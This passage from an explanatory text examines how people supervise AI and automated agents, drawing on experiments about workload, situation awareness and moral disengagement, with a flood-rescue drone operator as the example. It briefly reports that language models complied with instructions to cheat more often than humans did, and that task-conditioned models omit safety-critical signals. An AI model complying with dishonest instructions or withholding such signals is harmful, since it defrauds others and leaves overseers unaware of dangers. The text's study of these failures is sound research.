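The ceiling also depends on the performance threshold. If the rescue service accepts that the drones will miss more people, the operator can leave each drone alone for longer. With a neglect time of 18 minutes, the same operator could supervise ten drones. A claim about how many agents one person can manage therefore means little unless it includes how well the agents have to perform.

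The formula also assumes that the robots are identical and independent. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to attend to all the others. If smoke cuts one drone's neglect time from 8 minutes to 4, the person can no longer manage a team of five, because the other four still need 8 minutes of attention between them.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time as how long a simulated robot could run before it reached its goal or got stuck, but this overestimated it. Users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they often gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with long ones. Olsen and Wood therefore replaced neglect time with activity time, the time a robot keeps making progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time without adding 1. A car, for example, moves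 almost only while its driver is steering, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive about one car. The number of agents a person can supervise thus depends on trust as well as on what the agents can do.

### What lost awareness does to the number

Cummings and Mitchell extended the formula because a vehicle that needs help may have to wait for it. It may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another vehicle, or it may wait because the operator has lost SA and hasn't noticed that it needs anything. They add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

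**number of agents = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

If each drone in the example waits 2 minutes before the operator notices it, the formula gives 8 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 3 drones. The number falls even though the drones are just as capable and the operator solves problems just as quickly. The delay reduces the operator's capacity as much as doubling the time spent on each problem would.

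The arithmetic is more doubtful for queues. While one drone waits in the queue, the operator is working on another, so the formula may count the same minutes twice. Cummings and Mitchell say the formula gives an upper limit, not an accurate prediction.

They tested it with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission against enemy air defences, in two 30-minute sessions, one easier and one harder. A scheduling aid came in four versions. The simplest was a table of times. The second showed the same information as a timeline, and the third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. The fourth kept the timeline but also armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

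On average, operators took 82 seconds to deal with an aircraft after turning to it, and aircraft in a queue waited 35 seconds. When an operator failed to notice that an aircraft needed help, the aircraft waited 264 seconds. Loss of situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waiting times from the harder session lowered the predicted number of aircraft by 36% for the most automated version and by up to 67% for the others.

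Users of the version that recommended schedule changes unexpectedly became fixated on improving the schedule when they had a free moment. They lost track of what the aircraft were doing and then faced long queues. The designers had built the aid to prevent overload later in the mission, but it drew attention away from the present. An operator in the van could similarly overlook an unchecked flag on the screen while perfecting tomorrow's search plan.

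Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that only three people used each version, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. They also inferred lost SA from inactivity, counting any time when an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing. They would have counted an operator who had seen the problem but thought the machine should handle it in the same way.

Software engineers now supervise far more agents than this. "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes one engineer supervising about 50 AI workflows. By the original formula, a fan-out of 50 requires each agent to work for 49 minutes for every minute of attention it gets. An agent that needs two minutes of attention must therefore run unattended for 98 minutes. If each agent also waited two minutes before the engineer noticed it, the fan-out would drop to about 25. Agents that change the same program are also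 not independent, because one may build on another's mistake. Fan-out counts only the agents a person keeps running and doesn't measure how much that person knows about their work.

### Out of the loop

In the bottom-right cell of the table, the operator has little to do and little idea of what is going on. Researchers call such a person out of the loop, meaning they have lost track of a task because a machine has been doing it. The harm may stay hidden until the machine fails. The operator must then find out what is happening before taking over.

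Endsley gives three causes for this loss of SA: poor displays, complacency and lapses in vigilance, and a loss of engagement with the task. She cites a review that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing and to work with it correctly. Accident reports can't show how often pilots were out of the loop on flights that ended safely, so researchers need experiments.

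Endsley and Esin Kiris published the classic study of this effect in 1995. Participants made decisions in a car navigation task that used an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend an action. The study compared five levels of control: participants decided without help, received recommendations, approved the system's choice before it acted, could veto its choice, or left everything to the system. Then the system failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

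Participants who had worked under full automation took longer to decide after the failure and had lower SA. The loss was mainly at Level 2. These participants had noticed the relevant facts about as well as people who worked by hand, but understood less of what the facts meant. Intermediate levels of automation did less damage. Workload did not differ reliably between the levels of automation, so a workload questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

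Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. An operator who works out the order of rescue has to combine the water level, the distance and the number of people, while one who watches the AI's ranking appear can read the same figures without combining them.

### What happens as automation increases

One navigation task can't show whether this happens in general. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They distinguished four stages of a task that a machine can take over: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the van, these would be flagging a warm shape, warning that the garage is about to flood, proposing where to send the boat, and sending it. The degree of automation rises when the machine does more within a stage or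 takes over a later one.

For each experiment, a rank correlation measured how closely the ranking of conditions by automation matched their ranking on each of several outcomes. A value of 1 means the outcome always rose with automation, and −1 means it always fell.

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 0.51 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
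| SA | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation fails and the person takes over | −0.34 |

So more automation went with better routine performance but worse recovery from failure. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The harm was most likely when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing an action. In the van, that is the step from warning that the garage roof is low to proposing where the boat should go.

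The figures for workload and SA are weaker than they look in the table. The fall in workload was not statistically significant, and the fall in SA was only just significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.049). The SA measure also combined tests such as SAGAT with indirect signs, such as missing a fault or following wrong advice, so part of the evidence for lower SA was actually evidence of worse performance.

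Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who have less to do turn to other tasks and so lose track of the automated one. Consistent with this, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reports that the SA of drivers in automated cars deteriorates when they turn to something other than driving. If so, SA depends on how people use the attention that the machine frees, such as whether an operator reads the water gauges or answers email. Partial automation does not always free much attention, however. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed, with some studies reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

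Some experiments contradict the average result. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested 30 people on a simulated control task and found lower workload and higher SA when the machine made the decisions. People recovered less well from a failure when the machine had also been carrying out the actions. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that the danger begins as soon as the machine makes the decisions. People who no longer had to decide may have had more attention left for following the task, but that would depend on the task and on how much there was to follow.

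In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system, because complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree. Their objection is a good reason to test a new system with the people who will use it, and to make it fail during the test. It gives less reason to ignore the average, because a rescue service has to decide how much to automate before it has any results of its own.

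### Four drones at four levels of autonomy

Rebensky and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles the work in the van. They analysed data from 41 people, each of whom completed four five-minute missions with four simulated drones. The drones photographed possible targets, each of which had to be labelled friendly, enemy or neutral, and the participant then chose a route free of enemies for a convoy. The drones found about 92% of the targets and, when they did the labelling, were right about 92% of the time.

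The four missions differed in how much of the labelling the drone did. In the manual condition, the participant labelled every picture. In the advice condition, the drone suggested a label and the participant selected one. In the consent condition, the drone selected the label and the participant confirmed or changed it. In the veto condition, the drone labelled the picture and filed it as solved, but the participant could reopen it.

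| | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Targets identified correctly** | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| **Workload (NASA-TLX)** | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| **Participants who chose a wrong route** | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Advice saved almost no work, because participants still had to look at each picture and choose a label. Consent and veto both lowered workload and improved accuracy, and the small differences between them were not significant.

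In the veto condition, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found fewer of the targets that the drones had missed than in any other condition, including manual. This hardly lowered the overall score because the drones were right so often. By a rough calculation (92% of 92%), the drones would have identified about 85% of the targets correctly with nobody watching, so the participant in the veto condition added only three or four percentage points. A person who looked only at the total might still think the team was doing well.

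Rebensky and colleagues suggest that participants in the veto condition became complacent. That is plausible, but the study did not measure SA, so it can't show what participants knew when they let a mistake stand. If researchers tell someone that a drone is right about 90% of the time, that person might reasonably leave it alone during a five-minute mission. The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or number of manual photographs were far from the average, and these may have been the people who relied on the drones most or least. There were too few route choices to rank the conditions.

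The drones also made a fixed number of mistakes in each mission, unlike an AI that learns or plans its own work. For such systems, Endsley predicts what she calls the automation conundrum, in which the more reliable and robust the automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over. An AI that was wrong once in a thousand flags instead of once in twelve would give the operator far fewer reasons to check its work. The prediction rests mainly on research with older machines, but the problem persists with newer ones. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of 51 publications, Josten (2026) warns that people who supervise uncrewed ships remotely can fall out of the loop, miss problems that the automation does not report, and gradually lose the skills they need to take over.

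Some of Rebensky's participants disliked reviewing decisions the drones had already made. Average stress was slightly higher in the veto condition than in the consent condition, though the difference was not significant. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that people may find it stressful to have final responsibility for work they have handed to a machine. An operator who no longer felt responsible would presumably avoid that stress, but also have less reason to reopen a picture the drone had marked as solved.

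## Moral disengagement and how an AI teammate can encourage it

Bandura developed his theory of moral disengagement to explain how people with ordinary moral standards can do serious harm and feel little guilt. In his account, they keep their standards but find ways not to apply them to what they are doing.

Moral standards normally restrain people through self-sanctions, the guilt and self-contempt they expect to feel if they do wrong. Something has to activate these self-sanctions, and people can interpret a situation so that nothing does. Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, quote Bandura's conclusion that this permits "different types of conduct by persons with the same moral standards" when circumstances differ. Moral disengagement is therefore more something a person does in a particular situation than a character trait.

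Bandura wrote mostly about grave acts, such as killing in war, so applying his theory to the operator in the van is something of a stretch. Any harm the operator does comes from failing to act, and nobody in the van wants the person on the garage roof to drown.

### The eight mechanisms in the van

Bandura listed eight mechanisms of moral disengagement. In each, people reinterpret what they are doing, their responsibility for it, its consequences or the victim. The thoughts in the table are invented.

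| What the operator reinterprets | Mechanism | What the operator might think |
|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | "Clearing flags fast saves lives, so it's right to skip the gauges" |
| The conduct | Euphemistic labelling | "The garage is a deferred item" |
| The conduct | Advantageous comparison | "Before we had the AI, crews missed whole streets" |
| Responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | "The AI ranked the sites, and I only confirmed" |
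| Responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | "The AI, the pilot, the command centre and I all had a part in it" |
| The consequences | Disregard or distortion of consequences | "Whoever is up there will probably be fine" |
| The victim | Dehumanization | "It's one warm shape with a low score" |
| The victim | Attribution of blame | "They were told to evacuate on Monday" |

Several of these thoughts could be true. The AI did rank the sites, and crews may well have missed whole streets before. A true thought becomes part of moral disengagement when the operator uses it to stop caring about someone they could still help.

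Displacement of responsibility usually involves an authority, as when a soldier blames the officer who gave the order. An AI teammate has no authority over the operator, who can overrule it at any time. But its ranking appears before the operator has formed a view, so approving it can feel like going along with someone else's decision. *Rethinking personhood and agency* gives the typical excuse, "the system decided", and suggests that people find this excuse easier to use when an AI seems authoritative or human-like.

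With diffusion, the operator thinks that everyone is a little responsible, rather than that someone else is, and so nobody is responsible enough to act. The AI ranks the sites, the operator approves the ranking, the pilot steers the boat, and the command centre wrote the rules for all of them. The AI's developers can also diffuse responsibility. Mensch and Ochasi describe an interview study by Nichol and colleagues (2023) in which many developers of machine learning for medicine distanced themselves from responsibility for harm. If developers assume that operators will catch the AI's errors, and operators assume that developers have tested for them, both can miss an error without anyone feeling negligent.

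Some division of responsibility is healthy, because a boat pilot who also worries about drone batteries will pilot less well. It becomes diffusion of responsibility, in Bandura's sense, when operators stop feeling responsible for a duty that is still theirs, such as checking the ranking.

Distortion of consequences is easier when the harm is distant or delayed. After the boat has left for the house, the AI sends drone 2 on to the school, so nobody in the van can see the garage any more. The operator can keep believing that the person there is safe without denying anything they can see. This mechanism overlaps with poor SA, because avoiding information about the consequences is one way of disregarding them. Scores on a moral disengagement questionnaire might therefore correlate with SA scores partly because both measure some of the same behaviour.

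In Bandura's cases, dehumanization often came with contempt, as when propaganda described an enemy as vermin. In the van, it can happen without hostility, because the heat camera shows a person as a pale patch and the AI puts a number beside it. The designers had a good reason to use a heat camera, since it can detect people in the dark, but after thirty flags an operator may stop thinking of the patches as people.

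Mensch and Ochasi think that current AI is most likely to trigger displacement and diffusion of responsibility, disregard of consequences, dehumanization and moral justification. They give philosophical reasons for this list but no measurements. The list seems a sensible guess for the van, except that moral justification doesn't depend much on the AI, since a rescue worker can always say that speed saves lives.

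### States that look the same from outside

A visitor to the van who sees an operator approve one ranking after another without opening a gauge can't tell whether the operator is morally disengaged. A bored operator would behave the same way, but would probably welcome an alarm as something to do. A tired operator may care a great deal about the person on the garage but lack the energy to work out when the water will arrive.

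Complacency is harder to tell apart from disengagement, because both involve leaving things to the AI. But complacency depends on the AI's good record, so a complacent operator who sees it make ten mistakes should start checking its work. A disengaged operator could see the same mistakes and still not check, because they consider the mistakes the developers' responsibility.

People also confuse disengagement with a reduced sense of agency (the feeling of having caused or controlled something). Agency and responsibility often go together, but a person can feel one without the other. Parents feel responsible for a window their child has broken. A soldier who fires on command knows that they pulled the trigger, but may still feel that the officer is responsible.

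Finally, an operator may feel less responsible because they actually are less responsible. Royakkers and van Est (2010), in *The cubicle warrior*, assume that people can reasonably be held responsible only for what they do voluntarily and knowingly. If the AI sent the boat by itself and gave the operator two seconds to object, the operator would be right to feel less responsible. Lower responsibility ratings are therefore evidence of moral disengagement only when the operator's control over the decision has stayed roughly the same.

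### Felt responsibility beside an AI

An experiment with military drones comes close to meeting that condition. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators. In each trial, they read a scenario and decided whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some trials and clearly wrong in others. In the moral trials, an attack would probably harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops.

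Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with or without an AI recommendation. They then saw a picture of the outcome and rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

Participants rated their responsibility at 75.2 on average without the AI and 69.1 with it. The shorter time limit lowered the average rating from 73.3 to 70.8 overall, and from 73.8 to 70.3 in the moral trials. All three differences were statistically significant but small. The largest, about six points, is 3% of the scale, and participants who worked with the AI still felt largely responsible.

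Participants read about the civilians before the AI gave its advice, and they made the decision themselves. They nevertheless felt less responsible, which is fairly good evidence for displacement. The experiment can't show whether people who feel less responsible gather less information, because everyone had to review the scenario before the advice appeared.

There is also no sign that the participants decided differently. They attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was justified, 2% of those where it was wrong and 60% of the moral trials. Salatino and colleagues report no influence on attacks other than the type of trial. They had expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI, but they don't report how often participants followed its advice.

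The same four researchers had already measured responsibility and implicit agency separately in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025). People's explicit ratings of responsibility fell with both of the AIs tested. Implicit agency rose in the morally difficult situations. Psychologists usually measure it by asking people how long the gap between an action and its result seemed, because the gap tends to seem shorter to people who feel they caused the result. The two results come from different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a single question about responsibility misses part of what an operator feels.

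People also displace responsibility onto human advisers, so it matters whether an AI makes this easier. Schelble and colleagues (2026) compared AI and human advisers in ethically hard decisions. Participants reported less stress and felt less responsible when an AI advised them than when a person did, although they thought the AI performed worse. This fits displacement better than complacency, because people who were merely complacent should have felt more relieved by the adviser they rated higher.

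Lower stress doesn't necessarily mean that people thought less. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found no significant difference in mental load, measured with NASA-TLX, between people who received moral recommendations from a human, from an AI or from an AI that gave its reasons. Perhaps people feel less stress because they might not have to answer for the decision, though neither study tested that.

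People may respond differently to an AI adviser after working with it for longer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser, and then faced a dilemma between the lives of soldiers and those of civilians. About half moved towards the adviser's recommendation. But cadets with the robot often doubted its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them mentioned following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

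That is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out disengagement. A cadet who took the robot's option and then found a respectable reason for it would write much the same thing as one who had thought it through. The cadets also had time to write down their reasons, unlike an operator with a queue of flags.

Other people are less ready to excuse the decision-maker. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers rated how responsibility was split between people who had followed selfish advice and their advisers. A score of 50 meant equal responsibility, and higher scores put more on the adviser. The average was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, so observers held the decision-maker mainly responsible in both cases, and slightly more so when the adviser was an AI. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency,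 Misuse, and Misalignment*, likewise found that observers blamed a human more than an AI, even for the same decision. An inquiry may well hold an operator responsible even if the operator feels relieved of responsibility because "the AI ranked the sites".

### Moral choices beside a robot

In *How automation level influences moral decisions of humans collaborating with industrial robots*, Eich, Klichowicz and Bocklisch (2023) studied people's choices instead of their feelings. They gave 222 people, probably most of them students, eight written dilemmas set in a factory. In one, a robot has left its area and is heading for five colleagues, and the only way to stop it is to push a heavier colleague into its path. Half the dilemmas involved death and the other half injury.

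The dilemmas also described four degrees of closeness between worker and robot. At the lowest, they had separate tasks in separate areas. At the second, they shared a task without contact, and at the third, they shared one by handing parts to each other. At the highest, they worked on the same part in direct physical contact. The closer the collaboration, the more participants favoured utilitarian choices (accepting harm to one person to spare others). The effect was large, although participants' choices did not differ between the two middle degrees.

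Eich and colleagues suggest that people may have shifted responsibility to the robot, or adapted to its unemotional way of working. They did not measure responsibility, so this explanation is a guess. Everyone answered the dilemmas in the same order, from the most distant robot to the closest, so people may have become more utilitarian as they went along. There was also only one dilemma for each combination of closeness and harm, so the details of a story could explain a difference that seems to come from the robot.

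Even without these problems, a utilitarian choice would be poor evidence of moral disengagement, because an operator who sends the boat to the two people at the window may have agonised over leaving the one on the garage.

### Delegation and dishonesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examined conduct that participants would have recognised as wrong. In the first study, 597 people saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a machine report them and gave it instructions in one of three ways.

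| How participants had the rolls reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| They set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were nearly the same. People cheated more when they didn't have to give explicit instructions to cheat. Someone who writes the rule "if the die shows 1, report 6" can hardly avoid noticing that they are cheating, but someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference.

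The 15% figure needs some care because the dial had seven settings and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. If people had set it at random, about 14% would have counted as honest. Köbis and colleagues found the same main results when they analysed the reported numbers directly, so the pattern doesn't depend on how they classified people, though the 15% probably does.

Whether people delegate to a machine or a human seems to matter less than whether their instructions are vague. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they showed no clear tendency to ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human. A later study about tax found a small difference. On average, people wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a human to declare 85.0%. Köbis and colleagues connect their results to theories of moral disengagement, but they didn't measure disengagement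 itself, and answers to their exploratory questions about moral emotions showed no clear pattern.

For the van, the results suggest looking at what the operator has to tell the AI. An operator who sets the goal "most people rescued per hour" can leave the garage until last without deciding to. If the screen made them confirm "house first, garage second", they would at least have made the decision themselves. This extends results about small sums of money to decisions about human lives, and rescue workers have no wish to cheat anyone.

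A human assistant may also refuse. People told to cheat fully complied in only about 25% to 40% of cases, even though they lost money by refusing. The four language models, all from 2023 and 2024, complied in roughly 60% to 95% of cases, though newer models may behave differently. A colleague told to clear the queue and not bother with the gauges might ask about the garage, and an operator who delegates to an AI can lose that objection without noticing.

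*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an allocation experiment in which people who involved an AI in dividing money gave significantly less to the recipient. People were more likely to involve the AI if they attributed more responsibility to it, or if they had more generous inclinations. The link with generosity fits Bandura's theory well, because someone with no scruples about keeping the money has nothing to disengage from. Hiring conscientious operators therefore might not solve the problem. However, participants chose whether to use the AI, so some may have wanted to keep the money first and looked for an excuse afterwards.

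### The screen as a moral buffer

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy pilot, argued in 2004 that a weapon system's interface can act as a moral buffer. People find it harder to hurt someone nearby than someone far away, and a screen adds emotional distance to physical distance. A decision aid strengthens the buffer, because the operator can come to see the decision as the computer's. The operator may then act with less hesitation than they would in person, without noticing the change. Cummings therefore saw designing such an interface as an ethical task as well as a technical one.

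Royakkers and van Est apply similar reasoning to operators of armed robots, and they come closer than most writers to connecting disengagement with awareness. They argue that fighting through a screen leads operators to dehumanize the enemy and that disengaged operators reflect less on their decisions. As a result, these operators are not fully aware of the consequences of their decisions, or even that the blips they target are human beings.

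They expect this to get worse as operators move from controlling robots to monitoring them. They note that people who believe they have little control over outcomes are more likely to go along with harmful decisions. They also warn against a proposal to reduce operators' stress by showing them more abstract images of the battlefield, because operators who see less of the suffering also know less about it.

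Their evidence only weakly supports their argument. They quote drone pilots comparing the work to a video game and cite surveys in which people who were more morally disengaged were also more likely to support military attacks on Iraq and Yugoslavia. Neither shows that a disengaged operator notices or understands less of what is on the screen. They also report that drone operators suffer from emotional fatigue and tension at home, which a really effective buffer would prevent.

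### Moral enmeshment

In *Conscientious Centaurs*, Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, takes that suffering as a reason to expect the opposite. He writes about weapons that can select and attack targets without a human decision. He thinks operators can become morally enmeshed with such a machine and feel that what it does is partly their own doing. The weapons may therefore not spare soldiers from moral injury, as some writers hope, or leave them indifferent, as others fear. Moral injury is the lasting damage to people's conscience when they commit, witness or fail to prevent acts that violate their own moral beliefs.

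Alexander starts from the philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool form a new actor when they pursue a goal together. A Marine who fires a rifle can't control everything the bullet does, but doesn't blame the bullet. Latour's theory is hard to test, and a rifle doesn't choose targets. Alexander's comparison with a company commander is better, because the commander's Marines make their own decisions and the commander still carries a moral burden for what they do.

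Soldiers also form attachments to machines. Alexander cites accounts from Iraq and Afghanistan of bomb disposal teams that named their robots, grieved when one was destroyed and sometimes held something like a funeral. People who mourn a robot might plausibly also feel implicated in what it does, but these accounts are about robots that protected their teams, not robots that killed civilians.

The last part of his argument is about moral luck, which is when we judge people for things beyond their control. In Bernard Williams's example, a truck driver who is not at fault kills a child who has run into the road. He feels terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't. An operator whose AI kills the wrong people could feel the same way, even if they had no chance to stop it.

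Alexander cites evidence from the crews of remotely piloted drones. One large comparison found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, but other studies found more psychiatric symptoms among drone crews. He quotes a former commander who said that the battlefield was not 8,000 miles away but 18 inches, the distance from the operator's face to the screen. With a good camera, the screen may remove some of the distance that worried Cummings.

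These studies count against a simple moral buffer, but they don't establish enmeshment with an AI, because drone crews still make the decision to fire, as Alexander acknowledges. A psychiatric diagnosis also doesn't measure guilt, and these crews have other reasons to be unwell, such as having to go from a 12-hour shift at war to dinner with their children.

A person can also be disengaged at work and suffer for it later. Alexander himself notes that soldiers may not reflect on what they did until long after their service. The operator in the van might feel nothing when the boat leaves for the house, then think about the garage for years. For SA, only what the operator feels at the time matters, because they can still check things then.

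Enmeshment could increase or reduce that checking. An operator who feels the AI's misses as their own has a strong reason to look for them, but one who dreads finding a body might prefer not to point the camera at the garage.

### Which comes first

No published study appears to have measured moral disengagement and the three levels of SA in the same operators. Claims that disengagement lowers SA therefore rely on inferred steps. The operator would feel less responsible for the person on the garage, have less reason to check the AI's ranking, open the water gauge less often, and so know less about the water.

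The experiments support the first step of this path, since people report feeling somewhat less responsible when an AI takes part in a decision. The last step is close to common sense, as someone who doesn't open the gauge will usually know less about the water. The middle step, from feeling less responsible to checking less, is uncertain. *Rethinking personhood and agency* argues that people who feel less responsible may follow an AI's recommendations without scrutiny, but it is a conceptual paper with no participants. A six-point drop in responsibility on a 200-point scale may also be too small to change how often people check. If feeling less responsible does reduce checking, making operators accountable should lead them to check more.

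Poor situation awareness may also come first and make moral disengagement easier. Suppose thirty flags arrive at once, and an operator loses track of the garage and doesn't know that the water is rising towards its roof. They can approve the AI's ranking with a clear conscience because, as far as they know, it harms no one. They may even tell themselves that the AI must have had its reasons.

Alternatively, time pressure might make an operator feel less responsible and also miss more, without either one causing the other. The shorter time limit in the drone experiment lowered felt responsibility. Salatino and colleagues also describe a study by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in which people accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Participants noticed fewer of the automation's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

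All three explanations predict that operators who feel less responsible will score lower on SAGAT, so a correlation between the two would do little to distinguish them. Researchers would have to change how responsible operators feel and measure the effect on their awareness. They could tell half of the operators that each ranking goes out under their own name, and the other half that it goes out as the AI's. Everyone would get the same flags and the same amount of time. The researchers would record how often each operator opened the gauges, then freeze the simulation and ask about the water. If the operators whose names were on the rankings checked the gauges more often and answered more accurately, that would be the first direct support for the inferred path.

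A second experiment could hide the gauges from some operators and then ask how responsible they felt for the garage. Their ratings might well fall, but some of the drop would be justified, since people are less responsible for what they could not have known. The researchers would have to give the gauges back and see whether the operators looked at them to detect disengagement.

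## Level 1: noticing what matters

An operator who never opens the water gauge has failed at Level 1, perception, however much they know about floods. The operator in the van also has to notice the AI's mode, meaning which tasks it is currently doing by itself, and the confidence figure beside each flag. Missing data are harder to notice, because nothing on the screen marks a street that no drone has searched. The operator also has to notice the people the decision affects, including the second, smaller shape beside the first on the garage roof, which may be a child.

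### What the AI leaves out

The operator can only notice what reaches the van. Four heat cameras pick up far more warm shapes than one person could examine, including dogs, chimneys and car engines. Suppose they pick up 200 in ten minutes, and the AI shows only the 30 that it rates at least 50% likely to be people. A faint shape on the church roof, rated at 45%, never appears, so the operator can study everything on the screen without learning that somebody may be up there.

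The designers could lower the threshold to 40%, but if that doubled the number of flags to 60, the operator could no longer check them all. The filter protects the operator's attention but also limits their awareness, so whoever sets the threshold decides which people the operator can notice.

An AI may also leave things out because of how someone described its task. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, omit safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. An AI told to find survivors might not mention a leaking fuel tank in the same picture. The paper predicts that a clinician working with such a model will not find the omitted signal independently. This prediction is based on earlier research into automation bias (following a machine's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself)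 and was not tested on people.

### Five ways to miss something

Endsley's taxonomy of situation awareness errors divides failures of perception into five types. Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues applied it to incidents that German hospital staff had reported anonymously (*Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases*, 2016). The examples from the van are invented.

| Type of error | In the hospital | In the van |
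|---|---|---|
| **Data not available** | Nobody tells an anaesthetist that an infusion line still contains concentrated adrenaline | The AI has filtered out the shape on the church roof |
| **Data hard to detect** | A doctor on call for emergencies does not hear the beeper in a noisy ward | The confidence figures are in small grey type |
| **Data not monitored** | Staff move a patient without a monitor, because fetching one takes time | The operator has not opened the garage's gauge |
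| **Data misperceived** | Someone mistakes another infusion for saline, because the two look alike | The operator reads drone 2's position as drone 4's |
| **Data forgotten** | The anaesthetist hears about the adrenaline but forgets it | The operator forgets that drone 3 has not yet searched the school |

The first and last hospital examples are two interpretations of the same case. The anaesthetist took over a patient in the middle of an operation and later connected a fresh infusion bag. The fluid pushed the adrenaline into the patient, whose systolic blood pressure rose to 250. Schulz and colleagues could not tell from the report whether the handover had left out the adrenaline or the anaesthetist had forgotten it.

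Overload could contribute to any of these errors except the first. Moral disengagement would mostly show up as a failure to monitor data, because a disengaged operator can see and remember as well as anyone else.

### Why pilots and anaesthetists differ

In 1996, Jones and Endsley applied the taxonomy to 143 incidents from the American Aviation Safety Reporting System and traced about 76% of the SA errors to Level 1. Writers on SA often cite this figure to show that most failures begin with something a person did not notice.

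The pattern was different in hospital cases. Schulz and colleagues found an SA error in 163 of their 200 cases. Of all 200, 38.0% had a perception error, 31.5% a comprehension error and 12.0% a projection error. These percentages need to be recalculated as shares of the 163 cases with an error before they can be compared with the aviation figures.

| | Share of SA errors in aviation | Share of SA errors in anaesthesia and critical care |
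|---|---|---|
| **Level 1, perception** | 76.3% | 46.6% |
| **Level 2, comprehension** | 20.3% | 38.7% |
| **Level 3, projection** | 3.4% | 14.7% |

Schulz and colleagues suggest that staffing is less standardised in health care than in commercial aviation, so more people lack the training and experience that the higher levels require. Their data do little to support this, since the level of the error did not depend on the reporter's work experience. However, the test was weak because it only distinguished people with more than five years of experience from those with less, and the person who reported an incident may not have made the error.

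Schulz and colleagues also point out that a pilot always has the same instruments, while an anaesthetist has to decide what information to look for, such as whether a patient needs an arterial line, which measures blood pressure continuously. An anaesthetist who misjudges the patient and does without the line is missing information, which is an error of perception, but the misjudgement is also an error of comprehension. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are hard to classify. Their two raters initially agreed on the level in only 67% of cases. Some of the difference between the professions may therefore come from how the raters sorted the errors.

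If an error at one level had led to an error at another, the raters counted only the more basic one. This rule favours Level 1, so counting every error would probably have given perception an even smaller share.

Neither study shows how often people fail at each level in everyday work. People chose which incidents to report. They can easily describe a missed alarm afterwards, but may not realise that the problem was failing to think about the next ten minutes. The studies also do not cover AI teammates. The van is probably more like the hospital than the cockpit in that its operator decides where to point the cameras.

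### Perception under overload

Overloaded people narrow their attention to a few elements, which can be a sensible way to cope. In *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload*, Endsley and Rodgers (1997) found that air traffic controllers under high workload paid less attention to some aircraft and variables, and so kept track of the more important ones.

This strategy works only if people judge importance correctly. *Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit* notes that nothing consistently marks information as relevant, so a pilot may need to understand the situation already to recognise what is relevant. An operator who concentrates on the house because it has two flags is using the same strategy as the controllers, but the choice stops making sense once the operator notices the water level at the garage.

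Workload also tends to peak just as information about other tasks arrives, according to the same paper. A drone that flies into a crowded street may raise ten flags at the moment its battery warning appears.

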